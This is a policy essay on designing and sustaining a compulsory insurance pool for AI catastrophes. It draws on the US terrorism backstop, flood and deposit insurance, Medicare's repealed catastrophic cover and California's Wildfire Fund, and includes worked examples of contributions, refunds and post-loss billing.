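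Suppose an insurer collected $10 billion in premiums last year and loses $7 billion in an attack. It pays a $2 billion deductible and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $3 billion. The government pays the other $4 billion.

The government can get much of its money back through recoupment, a surcharge on commercial policies across the country. The insurance industry is supposed to bear losses up to a set amount, which rises with premiums. If the government pays for losses below that amount, it has to recover 140% of what it spent on them. For example, if the set amount were $50 billion and an attack cost $30 billion, of which insurers paid $18 billion and the government paid $12 billion, policyholders would repay $16.8 billion. For attacks with losses above the set amount, the government can choose whether to recover what it spent on the excess.

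Policyholders would pay these surcharges soon after an attack. Under the House bill of 2026, the Treasury would have until September 2031 to collect all required surcharges for attacks through 2029. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would raise federal spending by several billion dollars but reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, according to a summary in the Congressional Record (2026). The deficit would probably fall mainly because of the 140% rule, under which the government would collect more than it paid out for many attacks.

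### Four renewals and a lapse

| Law | Main change | Expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | The government pays 90% of losses above a deductible that rises to 15% | End of 2005 |
| 2005 | The deductible rises to 20%, and the government's share falls to 85% | End of 2007 |
| 2007 | Attacks by domestic terrorists also count | End of 2014 |
| January 2015 | The government's share falls to 80%, and the industry threshold doubles to $200 million | End of 2020 |
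| 2019 | Few changes | End of 2027 |

Two of the four renewals moved costs from the government to insurers. The expiry dates gave critics a chance to ask for concessions, and supporters could accept a less generous programme to keep it running for several more years.

They also gave individual opponents the power to hold up renewal. In October 2014 the industry expected Congress to renew the programme before adjourning, PropertyCasualty360 (2014) reported. The House passed a renewal that December by 417 votes to 7. But Senator Tom Coburn blocked it in the Senate, which adjourned without a vote, because he objected to an unrelated section on licensing insurance agents. The programme lapsed on January 1, 2015. The new Congress revived it within two weeks, with only four senators voting against. No attack happened during the lapse, and the effect on the market was small, presumably because almost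 everyone expected the lapse to be short.

An AI pool might not recover from a lapse as easily as the terrorism programme, which had well over 400 supporters in the House waiting to bring it back. If a pool's largest members wanted it to end, they would need only one senator to delay its renewal and then a majority willing to leave it lapsed.

In 2026 Congress began work early on the next renewal. The responsible House committee approved a bill by 51 votes to 2 in January, and the House passed it by 373 to 15 on June 29, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. All 15 opponents were Republicans. The bill would extend the programme from the end of 2027 to the end of 2034 and raise the threshold for certification from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029.

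It would also set deadlines for the treasury secretary, who currently has none. The secretary would have to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and normally decide within another 90 days. If information was still missing, the decision could wait until a year after the damage. The House made this timetable more flexible at the Treasury's request, according to APPA, an association of public electricity utilities. If the secretary missed the final deadline, the attack could not qualify. An AI pool would be safer with the opposite rule, so that an event counted as a catastrophe unless an official rejected it in time. Otherwise an administration could avoid an unpopular payment by doing nothing.

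The Senate followed on September 28, passing its own seven-year extension by unanimous consent after a 24–0 committee vote (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), so Congress still had to agree on one text. It had apparently not done so by early December 2026, and the programme will end in December 2027 unless it does. In June, a lobbyist for insurers said that they were already writing policies to allow for a possible lapse, so a sunset clause can reduce certainty long before the programme is due to end.

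### Does its support depend on charging nothing in advance?

The programme is easy to defend because insurers pay the government no fee for its guarantee, although they have to answer a yearly request for data. In *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026), Representative Mike Flood, the House bill's sponsor, called renewal one of the "must-pass measures of this Congress" and noted that the programme had never paid a claim. If insurers had been paying the government $200 million a year since 2002, the lack of claims would be a reason to ask for the money back.

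The history of other levies suggests that charging nothing until an accident happens helps a scheme last. Congress let the tax behind the oil spill fund expire at the end of 1994 and did not bring it back until 2006. It let the chemical and oil taxes that paid for cleaning up toxic waste sites expire in 1995, and took more than 25 years to restore them in full. In both cases Congress kept the promise to deal with the damage but stopped collecting from the industries. The nuclear operators' retrospective premiums, which are charged only after an accident, have lasted since 1975.

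Britain has charged in advance for terrorism cover since 1993. Insurers pay premiums to a mutual called Pool Re, which has a government guarantee and has built up a reserve of billions of pounds. It has lasted more than thirty years under governments of both main parties. Pool Re has paid for several attacks, including large IRA bombings in London and Manchester in the 1990s, so its members have seen where some of the money goes. An AI pool with no claims would lack that advantage.

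The American programme's supporters also benefit from it every year, because the lenders and property owners who asked for it in 2002 still rely on the insurance it keeps available. The Mortgage Bankers Association, one of the groups that wrote to Congress before the House vote, says there is about $5 trillion of outstanding commercial property debt. Property owners kept lobbying after the vote. Real Estate Roundtable's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) describes a campaign to attach the Senate version to the annual defence bill so that it could reach the president by the end of the year.

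Charging nothing probably keeps the programme's opponents quiet, while the yearly benefit to builders and lenders gives them a reason to fight for its renewal. An AI pool could also quiet opponents by relying on payments after a loss. Gaining committed supporters would be harder, because the pool mainly protects third parties, and developers already raise money without it. It might attract similar allies if hospitals, banks or cloud companies would sign contracts only with developers that belonged to the pool.

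Even charging nothing in advance works better for terrorism than it would for AI. Industry lobbyists say the guarantee has cost taxpayers nothing, but that is partly luck, since a very large attack could cost the government far more than it is required to recover. Surcharges after an attack would be spread over millions of businesses, few of which would owe enough to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile. After an AI catastrophe, five developers might owe $2 billion each, and all of them could afford to lobby Congress to change the terms.

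## Keeping support through years without a loss

Given the odds in the equal-risk example, even a pool with firm legal protection will probably pay nobody in its first twenty years. By then, most of the legislators who created it will have left office.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated. Suppose legislators initially think the developers' combined yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, which averages 1.1%. The chance of twenty quiet years is 67% if the higher figure is right and 96% if the lower one is. By Bayes' rule, after twenty such years the legislators should lower their probability for the higher figure from 50% to 41%. Their average estimate falls to about 0.94%, which would justify cutting contributions by roughly 15%. The cut should be even smaller for AI, because a safe record with old models is weak evidence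 about new ones.

Voters and households seem to lose interest much faster than this.

### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before the vote. They compared each county with itself at other elections and removed national swings. The president's party gained about

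0.454 × the change in ln(relief spending per person + 1)

percentage points. If relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the logarithm would rise by 1.70 and the party would gain about 0.77 points. At that rate an extra vote cost about $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness was a much better use of money than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million over two presidential terms, reduced disaster damage in the following term by about $49 million. Each dollar therefore saved roughly $7 in one term, and about $15 over the project's life, though these are averages and the next project might save less. But from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

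Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, and bigger projects won no more votes than smaller ones. Relief spending won votes when it went to individuals, but not when it paid for public work such as clearing debris. A catastrophe pool makes no payments to individuals in a year without a loss, and when it does make them, the credit may go to politicians who had no part in creating the pool.

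More recent evidence suggests that voters do care about prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention remained the more popular choice after people read arguments for putting relief first. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures.

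Survey answers have no consequences for the respondent, and the sample was not random. But both studies could be right if voters want prevention and never find out who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues suspect this happens, since relief follows an event that is already in the news. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not rule out this explanation. If lack of information is the problem, a pool can help by giving legislators and reporters something to discuss every year.

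### Households that drop their flood insurance

The US government has sold flood insurance since 1968, in one-year policies. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) studied the programme's records from 2001 to 2009 in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* and found that people typically kept a new policy, including renewals, for two to four years.

Some policies end because people move, and about 15.6% of Americans moved each year. The last column below is a rough estimate of how many people would still be in the same home if everyone moved at that rate.

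| Years after purchase | Policies from 2001 still in force | People still in the same home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 49% | 71% |
| 4 | 33% | 51% |
| 6 | 25% | 36% |
| 8 | 20% | 26% |

In the first two years, flood insurance policies end much faster than moving can explain. After that, they end no faster than people might move, although the moving rate includes renters, who move more often than owners. So many people seem to drop flood insurance soon after buying it, and those who keep it past the second year may be fairly loyal.

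People buy flood insurance after a disaster, but many don't keep it for long. After Hurricane Katrina, the number of policies rose by 14.3% in 2006, but fewer than half of that year's new policies were still in force three years later. People who made a small claim in their first year kept their policies longer than people who made none, perhaps because they had seen the insurance work. People with very large claims dropped theirs sooner. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some had moved away and that others thought a second flood was unlikely so soon after the first.

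Banks are supposed to make many borrowers in high-risk areas keep flood insurance, but the study found no significant difference in how long new policies lasted in high-risk and low-risk areas. Banks may check for a policy only when they make the loan. Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* is more encouraging. Of all the policies in force in 2012, close to 30% were more than six years old. The share was 35% to 41% in high-risk areas and about 23% outside the mapped floodplains. The studies differ partly because long-lasting policies make up a larger share of existing policies than of new ones.

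AI developers could not let their cover lapse under a compulsory pool if someone checked every year that they had paid. A developer that lost interest would have to lobby for repeal instead. The small-claims result suggests that a pool would keep more support if its members occasionally saw it do something useful, such as paying to investigate a minor incident.

### How Medicare's catastrophic cover collapsed

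In the 1980s, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, could leave its members with very large bills. Large majorities in both houses of Congress voted for the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, and President Reagan signed it on July 1, 1988. The act covered unlimited days in hospital, capped what patients paid each year towards doctors' bills, and added help with prescription drugs.

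Congress wanted older people to pay for all of this themselves. Everyone in Medicare would pay a flat premium of $4 a month, and those who owed income tax would also pay a "supplemental premium". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Sympathetic; Congress Outbid Him*, this was really a surtax of 15% on their income tax bill, up to $800 in the first year. A retiree who owed $2,000 in income tax would pay another $300. About 60% of older people owed no income tax and so no surtax, but the other 40% would provide most of the money.

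In *The Rise and Fall of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act*, Moon calculated that the act would reduce out-of-pocket costs for the 70% of members with the lowest incomes. Even the richest members would receive more from Medicare over their lives than they had paid in. But the richest compared the new premium with the new benefits, and for them the premium was larger.

They also had good reason to think they didn't need the benefits. An estimated 72% of Medicare's members had already bought private policies to fill its gaps, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Medicare Catastrophic Loss Prevention Act of 1987* (1987), a report on an early version of the bill. Others had cover from a former employer. The people with the best existing insurance often owed the most surtax, so the act charged them for cover they already had.

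Many retirees also misunderstood what they would owe. Only about one in twenty would have paid the full $800, but campaign letters warned older people about that figure, and many who would have owed little or nothing believed it applied to them. The act also did little about the expense many retirees feared most, a long stay in a nursing home.

The timing made matters worse, because the surtax applied to income from 1989, when only the hospital benefits had begun. The ceiling on doctors' bills was due in 1990 and the full drug benefit in 1991, according to the Social Security Administration's *Premiums in Effect for 1989* (1990). The cost was also uncertain. At the Senate Finance Committee's *Open Executive Session to Consider Medicare Catastrophic Benefits*, a speaker said that nearly 30% of members would have drug bills high enough to qualify for help, rather than the 17% first estimated.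 Meanwhile, new forecasts suggested that the surtax would raise more than expected. Senator Lloyd Bentsen thought the maximum surtax for the first year might fall to $500, according to the Pink Sheet's *Medicare Catastrophic Care Premiums May Be Reduced*.

By then it was too late for a discount. Congress received many angry calls and letters, and in August 1989 a crowd of older people in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, chairman of the House tax committee, until he got out and left on foot. The House voted for repeal by 360 to 66 in October, and Congress completed the repeal on November 22. It refunded the surtax and moved what was left in the act's reserve fund to another Medicare fund.

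In *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better* (1989), Representative Henry Waxman noted that Congress had passed the act and then repealed it by about the same overwhelming margin. Repeal took away benefits that many people needed, including the partial drug cover. Medicare did not generally cover prescription drugs bought at a pharmacy until 2006.

Developer A, which could pay for a catastrophe itself, is in much the same position as a well-off retiree with private insurance. A would probably understand its bill, but the public might misunderstand who pays and how much, especially if the pool collected the money through a surcharge on AI subscriptions. Lawmakers could avoid some of Congress's mistakes by starting full cover on the day the first contributions are due and by describing the contribution accurately.

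### Ten years of free deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers when an American bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. In 1996 Congress barred the FDIC from charging well-run banks with plenty of capital whenever the fund held at least $1.25 for each $100 of insured deposits. The fund had already reached that level, so more than 90% of banks paid nothing for their insurance from 1996 to 2006.

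The rule looked reasonable while few banks were failing, and none failed in 2005 or 2006. But if the fund fell below the target, the FDIC had to restore it within a year or charge banks at least 23 cents for each $100 of deposits. Banks therefore paid nothing in good times and faced a large bill when they could least afford it.

Free cover was also unfair to the banks that had built up the fund. Hundreds of new banks opened during those years and paid nothing into it. Brokerage firms moved tens of billions of dollars from their customers' accounts into banks they owned, and the fund insured those deposits without collecting anything extra.

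In 2006, Congress again allowed the FDIC to charge every bank according to its risk, even when the fund was full. But it also gave $4.7 billion of credits to banks that had paid before 1997, so most of them paid little in the first year, shortly before the financial crisis began.

| Year | Bank failures | Fund at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 0 | $50.2 billion |
| 2007 | 3 | $52.4 billion |
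| 2008 | 25 | $17.3 billion |
| 2009 | 140 | −$20.9 billion |

The fund's balance was negative because the FDIC had set money aside for failures it expected. It still had cash, and no customer lost an insured deposit. If banks had paid only 5 cents a year for each $100 of about $4 trillion in deposits, they would have added about $20 billion over the ten years when they paid nothing, close to the shortfall at the end of 2009. Instead, the FDIC had to raise its charges in the middle of the crisis.

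The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised the deposit insurance fund's minimum to $1.35 per $100 of insured deposits and removed the upper limit on its target. The FDIC then calculated that, to stay above zero through the crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s and the one that began in 2008, the fund would have needed about $2 per $100 before each crisis. It would also have needed a steady charge averaging about 8.5 cents per $100 a year since 1950. The FDIC adopted the $2 target and suspended the refunds it had owed banks when the fund was large. Its charges now fall in steps once the fund passes the target, but they never reach zero.

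An AI pool could copy those steps. If its reserve target were $2 billion and members paid $200 million a year, contributions might fall to $100 million when the reserve reached its target, and to $50 million when it reached $3 billion. Members would get a visible reward for years without a loss, and a developer founded in year fifteen would still pay something for its cover. Raising contributions from $50 million would also be much easier than raising them from zero, because nobody would have to argue again about whether members should pay at all.

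### Inspections and refunds

Nuclear operators have gone more than forty years without paying for another company's accident, but they hear from their insurers regularly. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of liability cover, sends engineers to inspect the plants and uses their findings to help set premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the operators' mutual insurer, also inspects its members. Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of all the companies, which puts pressure on those whose plants do badly.

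In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it usually had fewer than one. The inspections were only part of the reason, because the federal regulator had also become stricter and operators had their own reasons to improve. A reactor that keeps running sells more electricity, and American plants went from producing less than 60% of their possible output in 1980 to about 90% in the 2000s. The higher output probably helped the inspections last, since managers could see the benefit every year without having to imagine a meltdown.

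An AI pool would need to offer services with similar everyday value. It could test members' defences against the theft of model weights, investigate minor incidents, and tell every member about a flaw found in one company's model. Trout, Kvist and Dattani point out in their proposal for a mutual that most lawsuits end in settlements written by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong. Members might therefore learn things from the pool that they would not learn from the courts.

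A certificate from the pool might also help members win cautious customers. If A has sales of $50 billion a year, a certificate that raised them by 0.1% would bring in $50 million. If 80% of that were profit, A would gain $40 million a year, enough to offset its whole loss from the pool in the first five-developer example. But every rival would have the certificate too, so A would gain only if certificates persuaded customers to buy more AI in total, or if the pool graded its members and A did well.

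Refunds are another way to make years without a loss feel worthwhile. American Nuclear Insurers puts a large part of each premium into a reserve and returns what is left after ten years if the industry's losses have been low. This gives every operator a small financial reason to care about the others' safety. An AI pool could, for example, collect $200 million a year and return 60% of each contribution after ten years without a loss. After twenty years without a loss, it would have collected $4 billion and returned $1.2 billion, leaving $2.8 billion before interest.

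The nuclear insurers can afford refunds partly because the operators' retrospective premiums provide most of the money for a large accident. A pool that relied on its reserve might need the refunded money the following year, so it would be safer to promise refunds only from whatever the pool holds above its target.

Deciding who deserves a refund is harder. Each developer in the example has a 99.6% chance of causing no catastrophe in a given year, so a clean record is almost no evidence of how careful a developer is. The pool could look at near misses instead, but members would then have a reason to hide them. It would do better to base refunds on inspections and how quickly members fix problems, and to take money away from any member that conceals an incident.

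### Publishing what a catastrophe would cost

Under the US terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury asks insurers every year what an imaginary attack would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe how this "data call" works and propose a similar exercise for AI.

The Treasury began the data calls in 2016 and made them compulsory the next year for all but the smallest insurers. In 2026 it asked insurers to suppose that terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The instructions give the exact coordinates of the crash and the kinds of buildings it hits. Each insurer estimates its total losses, whether they exceed its deductible, and how much the government would pay. A separate company combines the answers so that the Treasury doesn't see any one insurer's figures. At least 90%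 of the relevant insurers reply. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

A yearly estimate of the losses from a hypothetical catastrophe would also be politically useful to a pool without claims. A legislator could learn, for example, that this year's catastrophe would cost $30 billion and that the pool could pay $10 billion of it. Legislators would learn more from this than from another annual report listing no claims. The estimate would also give reporters a reason to write about the pool and committees a reason to hold a hearing.

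Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI catastrophes may be harder to predict than terrorist attacks and that one might set off others around the world. But they argue that a bioweapon or a large cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already study, whether or not AI was involved. They also expect underwriters to calm exaggerated fears by discarding the least plausible disasters. That could happen, but a data call collects estimates of how much an event would cost, not how likely it is. One terrorism scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion, and that figure may not have eased anyone's fears.

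Carpenter and colleagues also credit the terrorism programme with creating a healthier insurance market. The government's guarantee probably contributed more to this than the data calls did, because the market had recovered years before the first data call.

In a scenario exercise for AI catastrophes, the pool should ask for estimates of the total harm to the public and of the share that developers, insurers and the pool itself would pay. If it asked insurers only about their own losses, those whose policies exclude AI could correctly answer that a catastrophe would cost them nothing. Developers would have to help write the scenarios, since insurers know little about what the newest models can do. If the estimates were repeatedly a hundred times the pool's limit, opponents would call the pool useless, so its managers would need to explain each year which losses it was designed to cover.

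### Do insurers make anyone safer?

Legal scholars disagree about whether insurers usually reduce harm at all. This weakens the argument, which supporters will be tempted to make after years without a loss, that the pool's inspections have prevented disasters.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that people overrate insurers as private regulators. Trout, who is more hopeful, summarises the kinds of failure that such critics have collected. Some insurers do little to stop their customers from becoming careless. Competing insurers fail to agree on common standards, or charge too little to win business. Others encourage customers to meet requirements only on paper or to hide damaging information.

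Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for company directors' insurance. Their book, *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), reports that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the companies they covered, even though the insurers paid when shareholders sued.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on cyber insurance in a 2025 paper about AI, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Insurers have sold cyber cover for more than two decades but still have poor evidence about which security measures prevent losses. Attackers change their methods, so old claims are a bad guide to new ones. After a breach, lawyers often control the investigation and discourage written reports that a court might see, so the insurer may never learn exactly what went wrong. Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, and many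 began to require basic protections such as a second login step, but an AI pool is supposed to prevent the first loss.

Trout agrees that insurers often fail to reduce harm. He argues that they succeed only when firms are already too careless and the insurer has both the ability and a strong reason to make them more careful. Firms may be too careless because, for instance, they are racing for market share or couldn't pay the damages they would owe. He looks at who is insured, what the risk is like, what kind of insurer covers it and how much competition there is.

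| What Trout looks at | Cyber insurance | Compulsory AI pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policyholders | Thousands of firms of every size | About five large developers |
| Competition between insurers | Strong, so a strict insurer may lose customers | None, if there is one pool |
| Losses | Frequent, and many fall on the policyholder itself | Rare, very large and mostly borne by outsiders |
| Stability of the risk | Attackers adapt | Models change within months |
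| Past claims to learn from | Many, but of limited use | Almost none |

The pool does well on the first three rows. Inspecting five companies in depth is affordable, and a member that dislikes a safety rule can't switch to a more lenient insurer. A single pool would also keep the benefit of its own safety research, whereas a private insurer's rivals may copy what it learns. The last two rows support the sceptics' case. Even a diligent inspector can't enforce the right precautions if nobody knows what they are.

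So a pool might well reduce harm from known weaknesses, such as poor security or skipped tests, but do much less about dangers that nobody has identified. Its managers should claim credit only for results they can count, such as serious faults that members fixed after an inspection. If they claimed to have prevented catastrophes, the first catastrophe would destroy their credibility just when they needed Congress to keep the pool open. Legislators might also treat the inspections as a reason to drop government rules, which would be a mistake while the evidence is this mixed.

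### Signs that a pool is losing support

A pool can lose most of its support long before anyone introduces a bill to abolish it. Some of the signs that support is fading come from the schemes described so far, and others are inferences about how a pool of AI developers might decline.

| Warning sign | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Members ask to stop paying because the reserve is full | Banks got ten free years this way, and their fund was short when they needed it |
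| Large members buy or build their own cover and ask for an exemption | They begin to feel that they are paying twice, like retirees with private insurance |
| A growing share of members joined recently and have paid little | Older members resent sharing a reserve that they built |
| Legislators propose more cover without higher contributions | Florida's hurricane fund promised about twice what it could pay |
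| Congress renews the law for months instead of years | Nobody is willing to spend time defending it |
| Members send junior staff to meetings and answer data requests late | Their executives no longer expect the pool to matter |
| Inspectors report fewer faults while incidents continue | Inspections may have become a box-ticking exercise |
| Surveys show that people greatly overestimate what they pay | An opponent can turn the mistake into a campaign, as happened in 1989 |

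The pool's board could publish most of these figures every year, including how many members paid late and how many inspection faults remained open. Members might object to that much publicity, and if the board gave way, that would be another sign of trouble.

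## Paying and refilling the pool after a large loss

Suppose the five developers with equal risks have paid into the pool in proportion to revenue for ten years. E then causes a $10 billion catastrophe and goes bankrupt. The reserve holds $2 billion, ignoring interest, so the other four members owe the remaining $8 billion. A has already contributed $800 million without making a claim, and it now owes another $3.4 billion for a rival's accident.

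The people harmed need money within weeks, while A has more reason than ever to want the pool abolished. California's Wildfire Fund, the existing scheme most like this pool, faced a similar situation after a fire in January 2025.

### How California's fund works

California courts make private electricity companies pay for property that their equipment burns, even if the companies were not careless. After the fires of 2017 and 2018, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) filed for bankruptcy, which froze fire victims' lawsuits against it. Credit rating agencies warned that they might sharply downgrade the state's two other large private utilities, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric.

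In July 2019 California's legislature created a fund that could pay about $21 billion in claims. Shareholders of the three electric companies provide half of the money, and customers provide the other half through a surcharge on their electricity bills. The California Earthquake Authority, which also sells earthquake insurance, runs the fund. According to the Authority's *Enhancing California’s Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), the fund was meant to last 10 to 15 years while the companies made their equipment safer.

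A company can draw on the fund once claims against it from a fire pass $1 billion. The state utilities commission later decides whether the company ran its system prudently. If it did, the fund bears the cost. Otherwise, shareholders must repay the fund up to a limit, which is now $4.3 billion for Edison. The limit does not apply if the company acted with "conscious and willful disregard" for other people's safety.

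The utilities have an advantage that AI developers lack. Most Californians can't do without the local grid, so the companies will still have customers after a fire.

### Declaring the event covered

The Eaton fire, which began on January 7, 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. Investigators concluded in August 2026 that it had started at an Edison transmission line unused since 1971. The fund's administrator had already decided in September 2025 that Edison qualified for a payout, according to E&E News' *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs*.

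An AI pool would need to act at least as early. E might say that a customer had removed its model's safeguards, and disproving that could take years. If the law requires only good evidence that a member's model was involved, the pool can start paying while investigators work out who was at fault. With E bankrupt, their findings would hardly change what anyone owes, but A would still want to know whether it was paying for bad luck or for carelessness that the pool's inspectors had missed.

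In California, the question of fault can stay open for years. PG&E's equipment started the Kincade fire in 2019 and the Dixie fire in 2021, and the company estimates its liabilities for the two at about $3.5 billion. It asked the state's utilities commission to review those costs only in November 2025. A year later, a proposed ruling would have spared its shareholders most of the costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026). Victims did not have to wait for the ruling, but penalizing a company seven years after a fire gives it only a weak incentive to prevent fires.

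The law also has to define what counts as one event. If a shared flaw made D's and E's models fail on the same day and each caused $10 billion of harm, the amount surviving members owe could differ by $10 billion depending on whether the pool's limit applied once or twice.

### Paying people quickly

In October 2025 Edison opened a voluntary programme for people who would rather take an offer than sue. RAND's *Why Quick Compensation Hasn't Replaced Eaton Fire Lawsuits* (2026) found that Edison made offers an average of 36 days after a claim was substantially complete. After two earlier fires that Edison's equipment caused, agreeing on how to mediate claims alone took more than two years. By October 1, 2026, the programme had received 5,000 claims and made 2,900 offers, about 80% of which claimants had accepted. About 60% of claims did not involve a lawyer.

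For a destroyed home, the programme put the average loss at $1.95 million and paid just over $850,000 after subtracting the owner's insurance. But people had filed claims for only a quarter of the nearly 6,000 properties with a destroyed building, while tens of thousands of parties were suing. RAND gives several reasons:

- The programme opened almost ten months after the fire, when many people had already hired lawyers.
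- Edison designed and ran it, so some victims doubted that it was fair.
- It subtracted the insurance a policy allowed, even if the insurer was refusing to pay that much.
- Some people thought they would get more in court, especially for rebuilding costs and distress.

An AI pool could avoid the first two problems by hiring an independent claims administrator before any catastrophe. It would need one anyway, because a bankrupt E could hardly run a compensation programme. The administrator could also pay advances. If the catastrophe harmed 20,000 households, advancing $50,000 to each would cost $1 billion, half of the reserve.

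### Deciding who waits

The Wildfire Fund had $14.4 billion in assets on March 31, 2026, and its chief financial officer warned that the Eaton fire could use up all of it, according to the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund. Early estimates put insured losses alone above $15 billion. The fund may pay less, because insurers in two publicly reported settlements accepted an average of 55 cents on the dollar. At that rate, $15 billion of insured losses would cost the fund about $8 billion, but it would still owe people for losses their insurance did not cover.

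California law requires its wildfire fund to publish a plan for winding up if it expects to run out of money within three years. The council has also considered giving priority to homeowners' and renters' claims, according to *Insured Eaton Fire Claims Could Exhaust California's $21 Billion Wildfire Fund*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. Setting that order would have been easier before anyone had a claim.

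Under the US nuclear liability law, if claims may exceed the liability cap, only 15% of the capped amount can be paid out before a court approves a plan for sharing the rest. The plan must set aside some money for illnesses discovered later. An AI pool would need a similar reserve if it covered engineered diseases or toxic releases.

In the example, the pool has $2 billion when the catastrophe happens and must wait for the rest. Suppose injured people and households claim $3 billion, and businesses and insurers claim $7 billion. If everyone receives the same proportion, each gets 20 cents on the dollar at first. If injured people and households are paid first, they get 67 cents on the dollar, and businesses and insurers get nothing until the members pay. Paying claims in the order they arrive would be the worst choice, because it would favor claimants who already had lawyers.

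### Billing the surviving members

In the table, the five developers are assumed to have had combined revenue of $100 billion a year before the catastrophe, including $5 billion for E. The fourth column shows how the bill would be divided using revenue after the catastrophe, if A's fell by three-quarters and the others' fell by half. The last column splits a yearly maximum of $800 million among the developers in proportion to their revenue before the catastrophe.

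| Member | Already paid in | Share of the $8 billion | Share based on revenue after the catastrophe | Yearly bill under an $800 million cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $0.8 billion | $3.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $337 million |
| B | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $253 million |
| C | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $126 million |
| D | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.1 billion | $84 million |

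If customers stay, the $8 billion is about 8% of the four members' yearly revenue. A might recover some of its share by winning E's customers. If the remaining members divided E's $5 billion in yearly sales in proportion to their own, A's sales would rise by about $2.1 billion a year.

The bill would be much harder to pay if the flaw in E's model turned out to be in every member's model and all four lost half their sales. The same bill would then be about 17% of their revenue. A would also lose $20 billion of sales a year, far more than its share of the bill. D has only $5 billion in assets and might fail. If it did, and the others had to cover its share, A's bill would rise to about $3.8 billion.

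The law could divide the bill among members in proportion to their revenue in the last full year before the catastrophe, so that they don't argue about whose sales fell most. A member whose sales fell further than its rivals' would lose from this rule, but nobody can know in advance which member that will be.

A cap of $800 million a year would make the bill much easier to pay. At that rate, members would need ten years to raise $8 billion, so the pool would have to borrow to pay victims sooner. At 5% interest, members would take just over 14 years to repay the loan and would pay a total of about $11.4 billion. If their ordinary contributions of $190 million a year also counted toward the cap, repayment would take about 22 years.

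The cap should be a fixed sum rather than a percentage of revenue. If it were a percentage and revenue halved, the members would pay $400 million a year. That would cover only the interest on $8 billion at 5%, so they would never repay any of the debt.

A long repayment period also leaves time for another disaster. The chance that one of the four surviving members causes a catastrophe within 14 years is about 20%. If the members did not rebuild the reserve while repaying the loan, the pool would have no cash to pay new victims.

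### What members should pay afterwards

The legislators in the earlier example were unsure whether the industry's yearly risk was 2% or 0.2%. After nine quiet years, their estimate, averaged over the two possibilities, would be about 1%. A catastrophe in the tenth year would raise it to about 1.8%, which would justify raising contributions by roughly three-quarters. By comparison, twenty years without a catastrophe justified a cut of only 15%.

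Members would face this increase just when they were paying for E's accident and possibly losing customers. The pool could phase it in over several years, but the pool would be short of money if another catastrophe happened during that time. If investigators found that E had caused the accident by skipping a precaution that the others took, a smaller increase might be enough.

### California adds money for the next fire

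California's legislature passed a new law in September 2025, before Edison's victims had been paid. It was still unclear then whether the Eaton fire would draw on the fund, according to minutes of the California Catastrophe Response Council (2025). Credit agencies were already warning that one fire might empty the fund, and lower ratings would have made borrowing more expensive for the utilities.

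The law closed the old fund to fires that started after September 19, 2025, and created a separate account of up to $18 billion for later ones. Customers will provide half by paying the existing surcharge until 2045 instead of 2035. Utility shareholders are responsible for the other $9 billion. The utilities will together pay $300 million a year from 2029, according to T&D World's *California Lawmakers Pass Bill That Will Add $18B to Wildfire Reserves* (2025), which comes to $5.1 billion over seventeen payments. The administrator can collect the remaining $3.9 billion if it needs the money.

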